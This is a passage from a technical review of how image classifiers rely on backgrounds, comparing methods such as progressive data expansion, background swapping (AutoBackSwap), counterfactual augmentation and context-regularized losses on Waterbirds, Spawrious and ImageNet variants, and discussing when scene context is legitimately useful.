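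Deng and colleagues start training on a balanced subset with as many images from each group as the smallest group contains. For Waterbirds, that is 56 per group, or 224 in total. After this warm-up, they add the remaining images in small batches, ten at a time in their best setting, and continue training at a lower learning rate.

They argue that *momentum* helps the network keep the core feature as the balance changes. With momentum, each step follows a running average $v_t$ of past gradients:

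$$v_{t+1} = \gamma\, v_t + (1-\gamma)\,\nabla L(W_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, v_{t+1}$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. After the warm-up, $v_t$ still points towards the core feature and adds to the weaker gradient from the new images.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On artificial data, the full method had a worst-group accuracy of 93.0%. Erasing the momentum after the warm-up lowered it only to 92.5%, while adding all the remaining images at once lowered it to 74.2%, so gradual expansion mattered far more than keeping the momentum. On Waterbirds, however, erasing the momentum made accuracy fall quickly.

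Most of the gain on Waterbirds came from the warm-up, after which worst-group accuracy was 86.0%. The expansion raised it to 90.3%. In the same experiments, group DRO reached 86.7%, and training only on the balanced subset reached 86.9%. The expansion helped only at a low learning rate. At a rate 100 times as high, worst-group accuracy ended at 85.4%, slightly lower than after the warm-up. Park and colleagues' texture experiments showed a similar weakness.

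Progressive data expansion needed the equivalent of about nine passes through the training data, while group DRO needed 92. However, progressive data expansion requires a group label for every training image, and the smallest group limits the size of the balanced warm-up set. A warm-up on 224 images probably works only because the network has already learned about birds from ImageNet. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, a small balanced set was not enough to train a network from scratch.

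Small differences in accuracy between these methods are hard to interpret. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 82.2% to 91.4% in papers that used it as a comparison, presumably because tuning differed.

### Giving the object new backgrounds

#### Training on random backgrounds

If the outline of each object is known, a program can paste objects onto other scenes to break the link between object and background. Xiao and colleagues did this to create Mixed-Rand, a version of ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds. They trained separate ResNet-50 models on Mixed-Rand, on the unedited photographs, and on Mixed-Same, a version with same-class backgrounds.

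| Training images | Accuracy on original photographs | On Mixed-Same | On Mixed-Rand | On backgrounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |

Training on Mixed-Rand raised accuracy on random backgrounds by about 18 points (Xiao and colleagues give 17.3 in their text) and eliminated the background gap. It also reduced accuracy on backgrounds alone to near chance (11%).

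This training also lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 12.7 points. Training on Mixed-Same lowered it by 10.9 points, even though the backgrounds in that set still predicted the class. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from training only on edited images, with their rough outlines and tiled backgrounds, rather than from ignoring useful scenery. Some of it may also come from losing finer links between objects and scenery, which Mixed-Same breaks as well.

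#### Removing the object or the background

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, kept the original photographs in the training set and added two edited versions of each. With $m$ as the object mask and $\hat{x}$ as the pixels that fill the gap, these are

$$x_{\text{cf}} = x \odot (1-m) + \hat{x} \odot m, \qquad x_{\text{f}} = x \odot m + \hat{x} \odot (1-m)$$

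The *counterfactual* image $x_{\text{cf}}$ keeps the background and removes the object. The *factual* image $x_{\text{f}}$ keeps the object and replaces the background. The total loss has three parts:

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) \; - \; \log\big(1 - P(y \mid x_{\text{cf}})\big) \; - \; \log P(y \mid x_{\text{f}})$$

The middle term rises when the network still predicts the label after the object is removed, and the last term rises when the network fails to recognise the object against a new background.

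On ImageNet-9, using both kinds of image raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand from 51.5% to 58.2% and lowered accuracy on the original photographs by less than one point. The background gap fell from 19.5 to 13.3 points. Training only on Mixed-Rand brings a larger improvement but lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs far more. Factual images alone raised accuracy on all four test sets, perhaps because they gave the network more examples of each object.

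How the hole left by a removed object is filled can determine whether a counterfactual image helps. Filling it with a neural network's guess at the missing scenery raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds, but filling it with tiles cut from the background lowered accuracy on Mixed-Same from 71.0% to 58.8%. The backgrounds in that test also contain tiles, so the classifier had probably learned to treat tiling as a sign that the object was missing. Chang and colleagues recommend trying several kinds of filling on each dataset.

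On Waterbirds, the combination raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 76.1% to 89.6% but lowered it on matching backgrounds from 98.4% to 94.8%. With only two classes, "not a waterbird" means "landbird", so the counterfactual loss turns an empty lake from a waterbird photograph into a training example for "landbird". This reverses the link between background and label instead of removing it, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy on matching backgrounds.

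Chang and colleagues also tested the method on the camera-trap photographs from the American Southwest. They scored how well the network separated the classes, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. At new sites, the best combination of counterfactual and factual images raised the score only from 70.2 to 72.3, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated runs. New sites differ in more than their backgrounds, so a smaller gain is not surprising.

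The method needs a mask or bounding box for every training image. Chang and colleagues suggest getting these from an existing segmentation network, which outlines objects automatically.

#### Automated background swapping

Roder and Schweighofer reduced this requirement to a few hundred roughly marked images. Their method, AutoBackSwap, works as follows:

1. A person marks the object in a small sample of training images by selecting squares on a 16 × 16 grid. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in a little over four hours.
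2. A small convolutional network, the detector, learns from this sample to predict which squares contain the object. It then produces a mask for every image in the training set.
3. The program cuts out the objects, and an image-generating network fills the holes they leave.
4. At each training step, the program picks an object at random, then a class, and then a background from an image of that class. It rotates, resizes and shifts the object before pasting it onto the background.
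5. The classifier trains on these combined images with the ordinary loss.

The program uses a strict detector threshold when it cuts out objects, to keep the original background out of the cut-out, and a looser one when it prepares backgrounds, so that no part of the object remains.

This method requires no background labels. In Waterbirds, 95% of the backgrounds from waterbird images show water, as do 5% of those from landbird images. If the program is equally likely to take a background from either class, it gets water half of the time, whichever bird it pastes on top. This holds even if the training set contains no minority images, because the program creates them.

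### Testing both approaches on Waterbirds

Roder and Schweighofer compared AutoBackSwap with several other methods on the full Waterbirds training set and on a version without the two minority groups. The test images included all four groups in both cases. Among the other methods, CORAL makes the statistics of the representations similar across backgrounds, and automatic feature reweighting (AFR) refits the last layer with more weight on images that are difficult for the network. Heavy augmentation is standard training with stronger random changes to the images.

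| Method | Extra information used in training | Worst group, full training set | Worst group, no minority images | Average, no minority images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Heavy augmentation | None | 74.3% | 15.9% | 61.5% |
| AFR | None | 78.6% | 22.2% | 64.2% |
| CORAL | Background labels | 78.4% | 22.0% | 65.0% |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 82.2% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
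| Last-layer retraining | Group-balanced images | 90.7% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | Mask for every image | 85.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | Rough masks for 287 images | 93.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Last-layer retraining, which refits only the final layer on a balanced set, fell from second place to last. Without minority images, a balanced set contains equal numbers of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the background still predicts every label. Group DRO fails for the same reason. The background rule classifies both remaining groups perfectly, so training on their losses does not discourage its use. Just Train Twice and progressive data expansion were not compared, but they would have the same problem. A network that follows the background would make few errors for Just Train Twice to collect, and the two pushes that cancel in Deng and colleagues' warm-up would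 instead reinforce each other.

The comparison on the full training set is less conclusive. Roder and Schweighofer used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so that they wouldn't need group labels. This may explain why group DRO did worse than in other papers. They also tuned every method on the full training set and kept the same settings after removing the minority images. Better tuning might narrow some gaps but is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 60 points.

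Waterbirds may also favour AutoBackSwap, which pastes objects onto scenes in almost the same way as the dataset's creators did.

AutoBackSwap's 13-point lead over Chang and colleagues' method without minority images may come from training only on recombined images, in which the background is almost useless for predicting the label. Chang and colleagues keep the original photographs in the loss, so a network can still lower part of it by using the background. The gap was even larger with a vision transformer, where worst-group accuracy was 89.8% for AutoBackSwap and 45.5% for Chang and colleagues' method, although nobody had tuned the settings for that network.

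### Results on generated dogs and vehicles

Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles avoid the problem of pasted test images because an image generator produced each picture whole. Spawrious shows four dog breeds in six settings and has two kinds of task.

In the *one-to-one* tasks, each breed has its own usual setting in 90% of its training images. The other 10% show a setting that all four breeds share. The test images use combinations of breed and setting that never appeared in training. In the *many-to-many* tasks, two breeds share one pair of settings and the other two share another pair. The test swaps the pairs, so each breed appears in settings it never had in training.

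The table gives worst-group accuracy for the three difficulty levels of each task.

| Method | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.1% | 34.5% | 71.7% | 81.1% | 50.7% | 51.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 31.6% | 11.3% | 25.9% | 50.9% | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.6% | 45.2% | 64.5% | 75.8% | 49.8% | 39.1% |
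| Group DRO | 91.9% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 77.6% | 47.3% | 47.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 93.3% | 70.4% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| AutoBackSwap | 88.9% | 72.5% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 78.0% | 64.3% |

Group DRO improved on standard training in all three one-to-one tasks, where the shared setting provides some images that break the link, but did worse in all three many-to-many tasks, which have no such images. The two methods that use the object's location did well in both kinds of task, though AutoBackSwap brought no improvement in the easiest task. Neither was consistently better than the other, so keeping the original photographs in training did much less harm here than on Waterbirds.

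Roder and Schweighofer created Spurious Vehicles as another many-to-many test. It has 256 images of each combination of vehicle (sedan, minivan, SUV or pickup truck) and scene (urban, highway, rural or off-road). Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with standard training, 4.8% with group DRO and 9.2% with last-layer retraining. Chang and colleagues' method reached 87.5%. AutoBackSwap reached 87.2% with its own detector's masks and 90.1% with full outlines.

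These results make it unlikely that AutoBackSwap works only on pasted images. However, all three datasets are artificial, and each image shows one clear object in one of a few distinct settings.

#### Why heavy augmentation may do harm

Heavy augmentation lowered worst-group accuracy in every Spawrious task, by 22 to 58 points. Roder and Schweighofer combined Mixup, which blends two images and their labels; CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label in proportion to area; and colour jitter, which changes the colours at random. They suspect that these techniques strengthen the network's preference for backgrounds. On Waterbirds, validation accuracy was about the same with and without heavy augmentation, so the network had still learned the training task.

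CutMix may teach the network to rely on backgrounds. If it pastes a rectangle of open water from a waterbird photograph over 30% of a landbird photograph, the new label is 30% "waterbird", although the rectangle contains no bird. This trains the network to treat water as evidence of a waterbird. Nobody has tested the three techniques separately in this setting, but mixup alone is probably not the cause. In Chang and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, accuracy on mismatched backgrounds was 76.7% with mixup and 76.1% without it.

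#### How accurate do the masks and fillings have to be?

Roder and Schweighofer tested AutoBackSwap with different grid sizes on Waterbirds. Coarser grids of 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 squares lowered worst-group accuracy substantially, while finer grids raised it only modestly and required more marked images.

Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the detector learned from masks that included every square touching the bird, but it fell sharply when the masks included only squares entirely inside the bird. These smaller masks leave the bird's edges in the background. The image generator may then rebuild part of the bird in the hole, and the next object is placed on a scene that still contains evidence for another class. When marking images for this method, it is therefore safer to include a doubtful square than to leave it out.

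The quality of the filling mattered less. Fillings from the image generator gave worst-group accuracy about 2 points higher than simpler fillings, such as scrambled pixels or the image's average colour. A fixed grey or random noise did worst.

Knowing the background type brought almost no benefit either. Worst-group accuracy on the full training set was 93.8% when the program chose equally between land and water, 93.0% when it chose equally between classes, and 93.1% when it picked any background at random. In the last case most backgrounds show land, but they are still independent of the bird. Breaking the link between bird and background evidently matters more than making land and water equally common.

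### Penalising attention to the background

A mask can also guide training without any change to the images. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised a network when its output was sensitive to parts of the input that an expert had marked as irrelevant. The version that Chang and colleagues tested adds this term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{att}} = \lambda \, \frac{\sum_j (1-m_j)\left(\dfrac{\partial\, \text{score}(y)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2}{\sum_j (1-m_j)}$$

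Here $m_j$ is 1 if pixel $j$ belongs to the object, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction is the average squared sensitivity of the correct class's score to the background pixels.

Ross and colleagues report that such penalties made models work much better when conditions changed between training and test. Chang and colleagues got weaker results. On Waterbirds, a moderate penalty raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 76.1% to 77.6%. A penalty 100 times as strong produced the heat maps that matched the birds best, but accuracy fell to 72.4%. The penalty helped more on the camera-trap photographs, raising the score at new sites from 70.2 to 72.2, and to 74.0 when combined with counterfactual images.

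A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of replacing the whole background. Suppose a network adds 5 to the waterbird score if the ripples in an image exceed a certain strength, and nothing otherwise. In a photograph with strong ripples, a slight change to the water has no effect on the score, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. Replacing the lake with forest would still lower the score by 5. A network can therefore keep the penalty low by becoming insensitive to slight changes in the background while still relying on it.

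#### Do better explanations mean better behaviour?

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested how closely improvements in heat maps correspond to changes in a model's behaviour. They pasted pictures of clothing onto CIFAR-10 photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background whose class matched the clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test, it matched the label only by chance.

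One study trained a ResNet-18 from random weights and a pretrained vision transformer with four terms added to the standard loss. The first penalises heat-map importance outside the object, and the second rewards a heat map that matches the object's mask. The other two use altered images, one to train the network to recognise the object on a plain background and the other to train it to be undecided when the object is missing.

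The additions that act on the heat map increased the share of importance on the object by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heat maps less. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each addition by the accuracy it gave in the main test, so these gains may be slightly too high.

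They also measured behaviour more directly by subtracting accuracy on the shortcut alone from accuracy on the object alone. Training on isolated objects increased this difference most reliably, especially for the coloured square and for backgrounds strongly linked to the label. Training the network to give no class preference when the object was absent was the least reliable method. Chang and colleagues had likewise found that training for equal probabilities on counterfactual images worked poorly.

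Dembinsky and colleagues' gains are much smaller than those AutoBackSwap achieved on Waterbirds. The tasks and networks differ, but one likely reason is that Dembinsky and colleagues also computed the loss on the original images, which still contained the shortcuts.

A heat map can become less accurate while looking better. Dembinsky and colleagues tested the maps' accuracy by altering the pixels each map ranked as most important and measuring how soon the network's answer changed. For the ResNet-18 with the most reliable coloured square, combining all four additions improved the network's accuracy, reduced its reliance on the square and moved the heat maps onto the clothing. But the maps became worse at identifying the pixels that affected the answer. They conclude that the maps had shifted towards the object more than the network's behaviour had.

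None of the additions worked well against the colour tint, because the tint covers the object as well as the background. A mask separates pixels, so it can't separate two features that share the same pixels. AutoBackSwap has the same limitation, since a tinted object keeps its tint on any background.

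## When is a classifier right to use the background?

A classifier that ignores the background loses useful evidence when the object is hard to recognise. *The role of context in object recognition* (Oliva and Torralba, 2007) gives small, partly hidden and camouflaged objects as examples. One of its pictures shows a street with two identical shapes, one turned by 90 degrees. People see one as a car and the other as a pedestrian only because of how each is oriented within the street.

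### Weighing the scene against the object

Bayes' rule shows how much a scene should count. Suppose a bird is either a gull or a crow. Let $o$ be its appearance and $s$ the scene, and assume that each species looks the same in every scene. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{gull} \mid o, s)}{P(\text{crow} \mid o, s)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{gull})}{P(o \mid \text{crow})} \times \frac{P(\text{gull} \mid s)}{P(\text{crow} \mid s)}$$

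On a hypothetical beach, 90% of the birds are gulls and 10% are crows. In blurred photographs, a bird looks like its own species 60% of the time and like the other species 40% of the time. If a blurred bird looks like a crow, its appearance favours "crow" by 3 to 2, but the beach favours "gull" by 9 to 1. The combined odds are 9 × 2/3, or 6 to 1 for a gull, a probability of 86%. The best answer for every blurred bird on this beach is therefore "gull", which is right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for going by appearance alone.

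On a second beach, where 20% of the birds are gulls, the correct odds of gull to crow for the same photograph are 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, or 6 to 1 for a crow. A classifier that still uses the first beach's frequencies calls every blurred bird a gull and is right 20% of the time, while one that goes by appearance alone is still right 60% of the time.

Clear photographs are much less vulnerable to errors caused by the background. If a clear bird looks like its own species 99.5% of the time, the appearance of a crow favours "crow" by 199 to 1. This outweighs the 9 to 1 odds in favour of "gull" on the first beach, so the classifier follows appearance on both beaches. But if the training set had 1,000 beach photographs of gulls for every one of a crow, the odds for a clear crow on a beach would be about 5 to 1 in favour of "gull". A training set that exaggerates the link between scene and object can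 cause errors even when the object is easy to recognise.

### How people use scenes

*Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (Torralba, 2003) describes a model that works much like the prior in Bayes' rule. It uses statistics of simple features across the whole image to predict which objects are present, where they are and how large they appear. A detector can then concentrate on the likely places and sizes.

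People also use the surrounding scene to recognize objects, especially small ones. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, marked an object's position with a box, showed the photograph for 200 milliseconds and asked people to type the object's name. Showing the whole photograph instead of only the contents of the box made people 4.7 times as accurate for the smallest objects, but only 1.1 times as accurate for the largest.

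A rough impression of the scene was enough to help people. Moderate blurring of the surroundings did no harm, and seeing the scene for even 25 milliseconds before the object appeared also helped. But replacing the surroundings with a texture that had the same simple image statistics did not help, and slightly lowered people's accuracy. The layout of the scene therefore seems to matter, which is compatible with models like Torralba's if they record where in the image each feature occurs.

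*When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports how accurately people recognized objects in their original scenes, alone in a box, or pasted into other photographs. These other photographs were called matching if they came from the object's own class and mismatched if they came from another class. Object size is in degrees of visual angle.

| Object size | Original scene | Box only | Pasted, matching scene | Pasted, mismatched scene |
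|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1° | 56.0% | 10.1% | 18.8% | 5.9% |
| 1.75–2.25° | 66.8% | 38.9% | 48.6% | 22.3% |
| 3.5–4.5° | 78.9% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 38.8% |
| 7–9° | 88.7% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 59.0% |

At every object size, people recognised objects less often in a mismatched scene than with almost no scene, so they do not simply ignore misleading surroundings. Pasting itself also reduced recognition, since people recognised the largest objects less often in a matching scene than in the box alone. The difference between the last two columns is therefore the best measure of the scene's effect. The background gap compares two edited versions of each image for the same reason.

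Bomatter and colleagues also made computer-generated pictures of homes in which objects floated, stood in unlikely places or were the wrong size. Enlarging an object to between two and four times its normal size lowered people's accuracy, even though larger objects are usually easier to recognise.

Some psychologists dispute that scenes change what people see. According to Oliva and Torralba, Hollingworth and Henderson argued that the effect could be a response bias, in which someone who sees a farm guesses "tractor". The dispute matters for theories of perception, but much less for judging a classifier, because an informed guess is the right response under Bayes' rule when the object is unclear.

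#### How far the comparison with networks is fair

*Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations between brains and deep networks* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) tested VGG-16 on scenes that earlier studies had shown to people. Moving objects from matching to mismatched scenes lowered the network's accuracy by 27 percentage points, or by 20 if the correct label could be any of its top five guesses. People's accuracy fell by 14 points in one study and 13 in another.

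Not all networks depend on scenes more than people do. Averaged over the four sizes in the table, the difference between matching and mismatched scenes is about 20 points for people. In the same comparison, it is 33 points for CRTNet, which Bomatter and colleagues designed to use context, and 9 points for Faster R-CNN, an object detector.

The test conditions also differ. In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) showed people small objects at one of nine positions for 32 milliseconds, then another image to interrupt visual processing. The networks received larger, centred objects. People did best on plain white backgrounds, whereas the networks did as well or better on matching scenes. Zhang and colleagues found that context helped people, which seems to conflict with this result, but their participants already knew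 where to look. In Seijdel and colleagues' experiment, a white background also made the object easier to find.

Both people and networks recognise objects better in matching scenes than in mismatched ones, though the direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. Bomatter and colleagues consider a completely fair comparison between people and networks almost impossible because people have decades of visual experience. Seijdel and colleagues found that adding noise only to the object lowered the networks' accuracy modestly in matching scenes and severely in mismatched ones, as we would expect if the scene matters more when the object is unclear.

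### Classifying the object and the scene separately

An ordinary network mixes evidence from object and background in one score, so it is hard to control how much the background counts. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Segment to Recognize Robustly*, keep the two apart:

1. A detector looks for a general type of object, such as "mushroom", and a segmentation network outlines it.
2. One classifier receives the object, and another receives the image with the object masked out.
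3. A simple rule or a small trained model combines their class scores, for example by averaging them.
4. If the first step finds no object, an ordinary classifier uses the whole image.

The experiments used mushroom species (FungiTastic), dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) and Spawrious, in which the backgrounds change between training and test images. They also used Hard ImageNet, which contains 15 ImageNet classes with strongly predictive backgrounds, and newly collected test images of those classes with unusual backgrounds.

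| Classifier | FungiTastic | Stanford Dogs | Hard ImageNet | Hard ImageNet, unusual backgrounds | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 43.5% | 88.5% | 97.3% | 80.9% | 38.7% |
| Object | 44.0% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 95.4% |
| Background | 23.8% | 50.8% | 96.2% | 79.0% | 2.4% |
| Object and background | 46.7% | 89.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 88.4% |
| Two whole-image classifiers | 47.8% | 90.3% | 97.9% | 83.9% | 38.1% |
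| Two object classifiers | 48.2% | 91.0% | not tested | not tested | 96.3% |

On Spawrious, combining the object classifier with a background classifier lowered accuracy by 7 points, but the combination was still about 50 points more accurate than the whole-image classifier. On FungiTastic and Hard ImageNet, the combination did better than any single classifier. But combining two classifiers usually raises accuracy even if both use the same kind of input. Two object classifiers did better than object plus background on FungiTastic, and two whole-image classifiers came within half a point of object plus background on both Hard ImageNet tests. The gains on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence that the background itself helped.

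The background classifier may also learn from the object's outline. With accurate masks, it was right for 66% of Hard ImageNet images with constant backgrounds, probably because the hole revealed the object's shape.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, replaced the background classifier with one that uses the whole image. A detector proposes boxes and gives each an "objectness" score $w_k$ for how likely it is to contain a complete object. The classifier names the contents of each box with confidence $p_k$, and the method selects the box with the largest $w_k p_k$. It uses that box's answer if

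$$w_k\, p_k > w_1\, p_{\text{full}}$$

and the whole-image answer otherwise. Here $w_1$ is the highest objectness score in the image and $p_{\text{full}}$ is the confidence for the whole image. If the selected box also has the highest objectness score, the weights cancel and the more confident answer is used.

The table shows results for a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet in the usual way. CounterAnimal and ObjectNet appeared earlier. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify.

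| Test images | Whole image | Centre crop | Object box | Box and whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| CounterAnimal, common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| CounterAnimal, uncommon backgrounds | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |

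The combined method was at least as accurate as the whole-image classifier on every test set in the table, and raised accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds. Cropping to the centre of the image, with no detector, gave most of the improvement on ObjectNet and on the uncommon CounterAnimal backgrounds, so much of the gain there may come from enlarging the object. The benefit of locating the object is clearest on ImageNet-A, where a centre crop added 3 points and the object box added 20.

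Finding the right object is the main practical difficulty. On Hard ImageNet, using the object box lowered accuracy by 5 points, which Janouskova and colleagues attribute to poor localisation. When they used the true label to guide the detector, the combined method did better than the whole-image classifier. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* also reports large gains from masking backgrounds without further training, provided the method can identify the relevant object.

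A mushroom's surroundings may help identify it, since many species grow only in certain habitats. In the 2025 experiments, a ConvNeXt had 47.6% accuracy on whole FungiTastic images, 45.0% on object boxes and 48.2% with both. But in the 2024 experiments, the whole-image and background classifiers both identified some mushrooms correctly and with high confidence, apparently because of a hand in the picture or a training photograph taken from almost the same viewpoint. Janouskova and colleagues warn against eating a mushroom if the object classifier is uncertain, even if the other classifiers are confident.

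### Suppressing the background

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, take the opposite approach and train a network to get no evidence from the background. Let $g_k(p)$ be the evidence at position $p$ for the correct class over class $k$, as in the earlier analysis of clutter. Their loss for one image is

$$\ell = \log \sum_k \exp\Big( -\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{object}} g_k(p) \; + \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{background}} |g_k(p)| \Big)$$

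The standard loss has $-g_k(p)$ in both sums, so evidence for the correct class lowers the loss wherever in the image it comes from. The new loss increases with any background evidence, even if it supports the correct class.

For example, if there are two classes and the object contributes 3 units of evidence for the correct class and the background contributes 2, the standard loss is $\log(1 + e^{-5})$, or 0.007. The new loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.31, and it would fall to 0.05 if the background contributed nothing. The method needs object masks only during training.

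Setpal and Liu tested a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds whose training set had no minority images, and on ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds. For comparison, they trained another network with the background masked out of every training image.

| Training | Waterbirds, familiar | Waterbirds, shifted | ImageNet, familiar | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.5% | 38.4% | 82.3% | 74.7% |
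| Background masked out | 92.3% | 64.4% | 80.7% | 75.5% |
| New loss | 94.4% | 79.1% | 81.3% | 76.8% |

On shifted backgrounds, the new loss raised accuracy by 41 points on Waterbirds and 2 points on ImageNet. On familiar backgrounds, it lowered accuracy by 4 points on Waterbirds and 1 point on ImageNet. It did better than masking out the background on all four tests. One likely reason is that real scenery is unfamiliar clutter to a network trained on masked images, as it probably was to the network trained on birds against grey.

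Combining the object and the whole image avoided the loss on familiar ImageNet photographs, but it requires a detector and several classifications for every new image. Setpal and Liu's method needs only one ordinary network at test time. The two methods have not been tested with the same networks and test sets, so their accuracies do not show which is better.

### Is background invariance the right aim?

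Setpal and Liu regard the lower accuracy on familiar backgrounds as an expected tradeoff for robustness. On this view, any use of the background is a defect, because the developer rarely knows how scenes will change after training. Janouskova and colleagues object to calling every frequent pairing of object and background "spurious". They see the fault as relying on a background that is unfamiliar or conflicts with the object.

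Results on ordinary photographs support the second view. Xiao and colleagues found that classifiers needed the background to label about 35% of images correctly, and Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points without natural scenery. Given only the background, some of Bersch and colleagues' networks included the missing object among their top five guesses about 40% of the time.

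Suppressing the background is most justified when errors on rare combinations are especially harmful. On the first beach, calling every blurred bird a gull gives 90% accuracy overall but 0% for crows. Using appearance alone gives 60% for both species. A developer should therefore use the scene if the goal is average accuracy on that beach, but ignore it if the goal is accuracy on the worst group. A better classifier would not remove this conflict, because the blurred photographs contain too little information about the bird.

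A classifier can recognise a clearly visible crow on any beach and still use the scene to identify birds that are hard to see. The difficulty is determining when the object alone gives a reliable prediction. The 2025 method uses the network's confidence for this, but a network can be highly confident in a wrong prediction. On Spawrious, adding the whole image to a ResNet-50's object classifier lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 91.9%.

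The two views therefore call for different changes in benchmark scores:

| Score | If any background use is a defect | If only misplaced reliance is a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar backgrounds | May fall | Should stay the same or rise |
| Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds | Should rise | Should rise for recognisable objects |
| Background gap | Should shrink to zero | Can remain if accuracy on mismatched backgrounds is high |
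| Accuracy on backgrounds alone | Should fall to chance | Can remain high |

Whether we count all background use as a defect can reverse the ranking of two networks. Xiao and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s on ImageNet-9, and the one trained on nine classes had the larger background gap. That network is worse if any background use is a defect, but better if using helpful scenery is legitimate, because its larger gap comes from higher accuracy on matching backgrounds.
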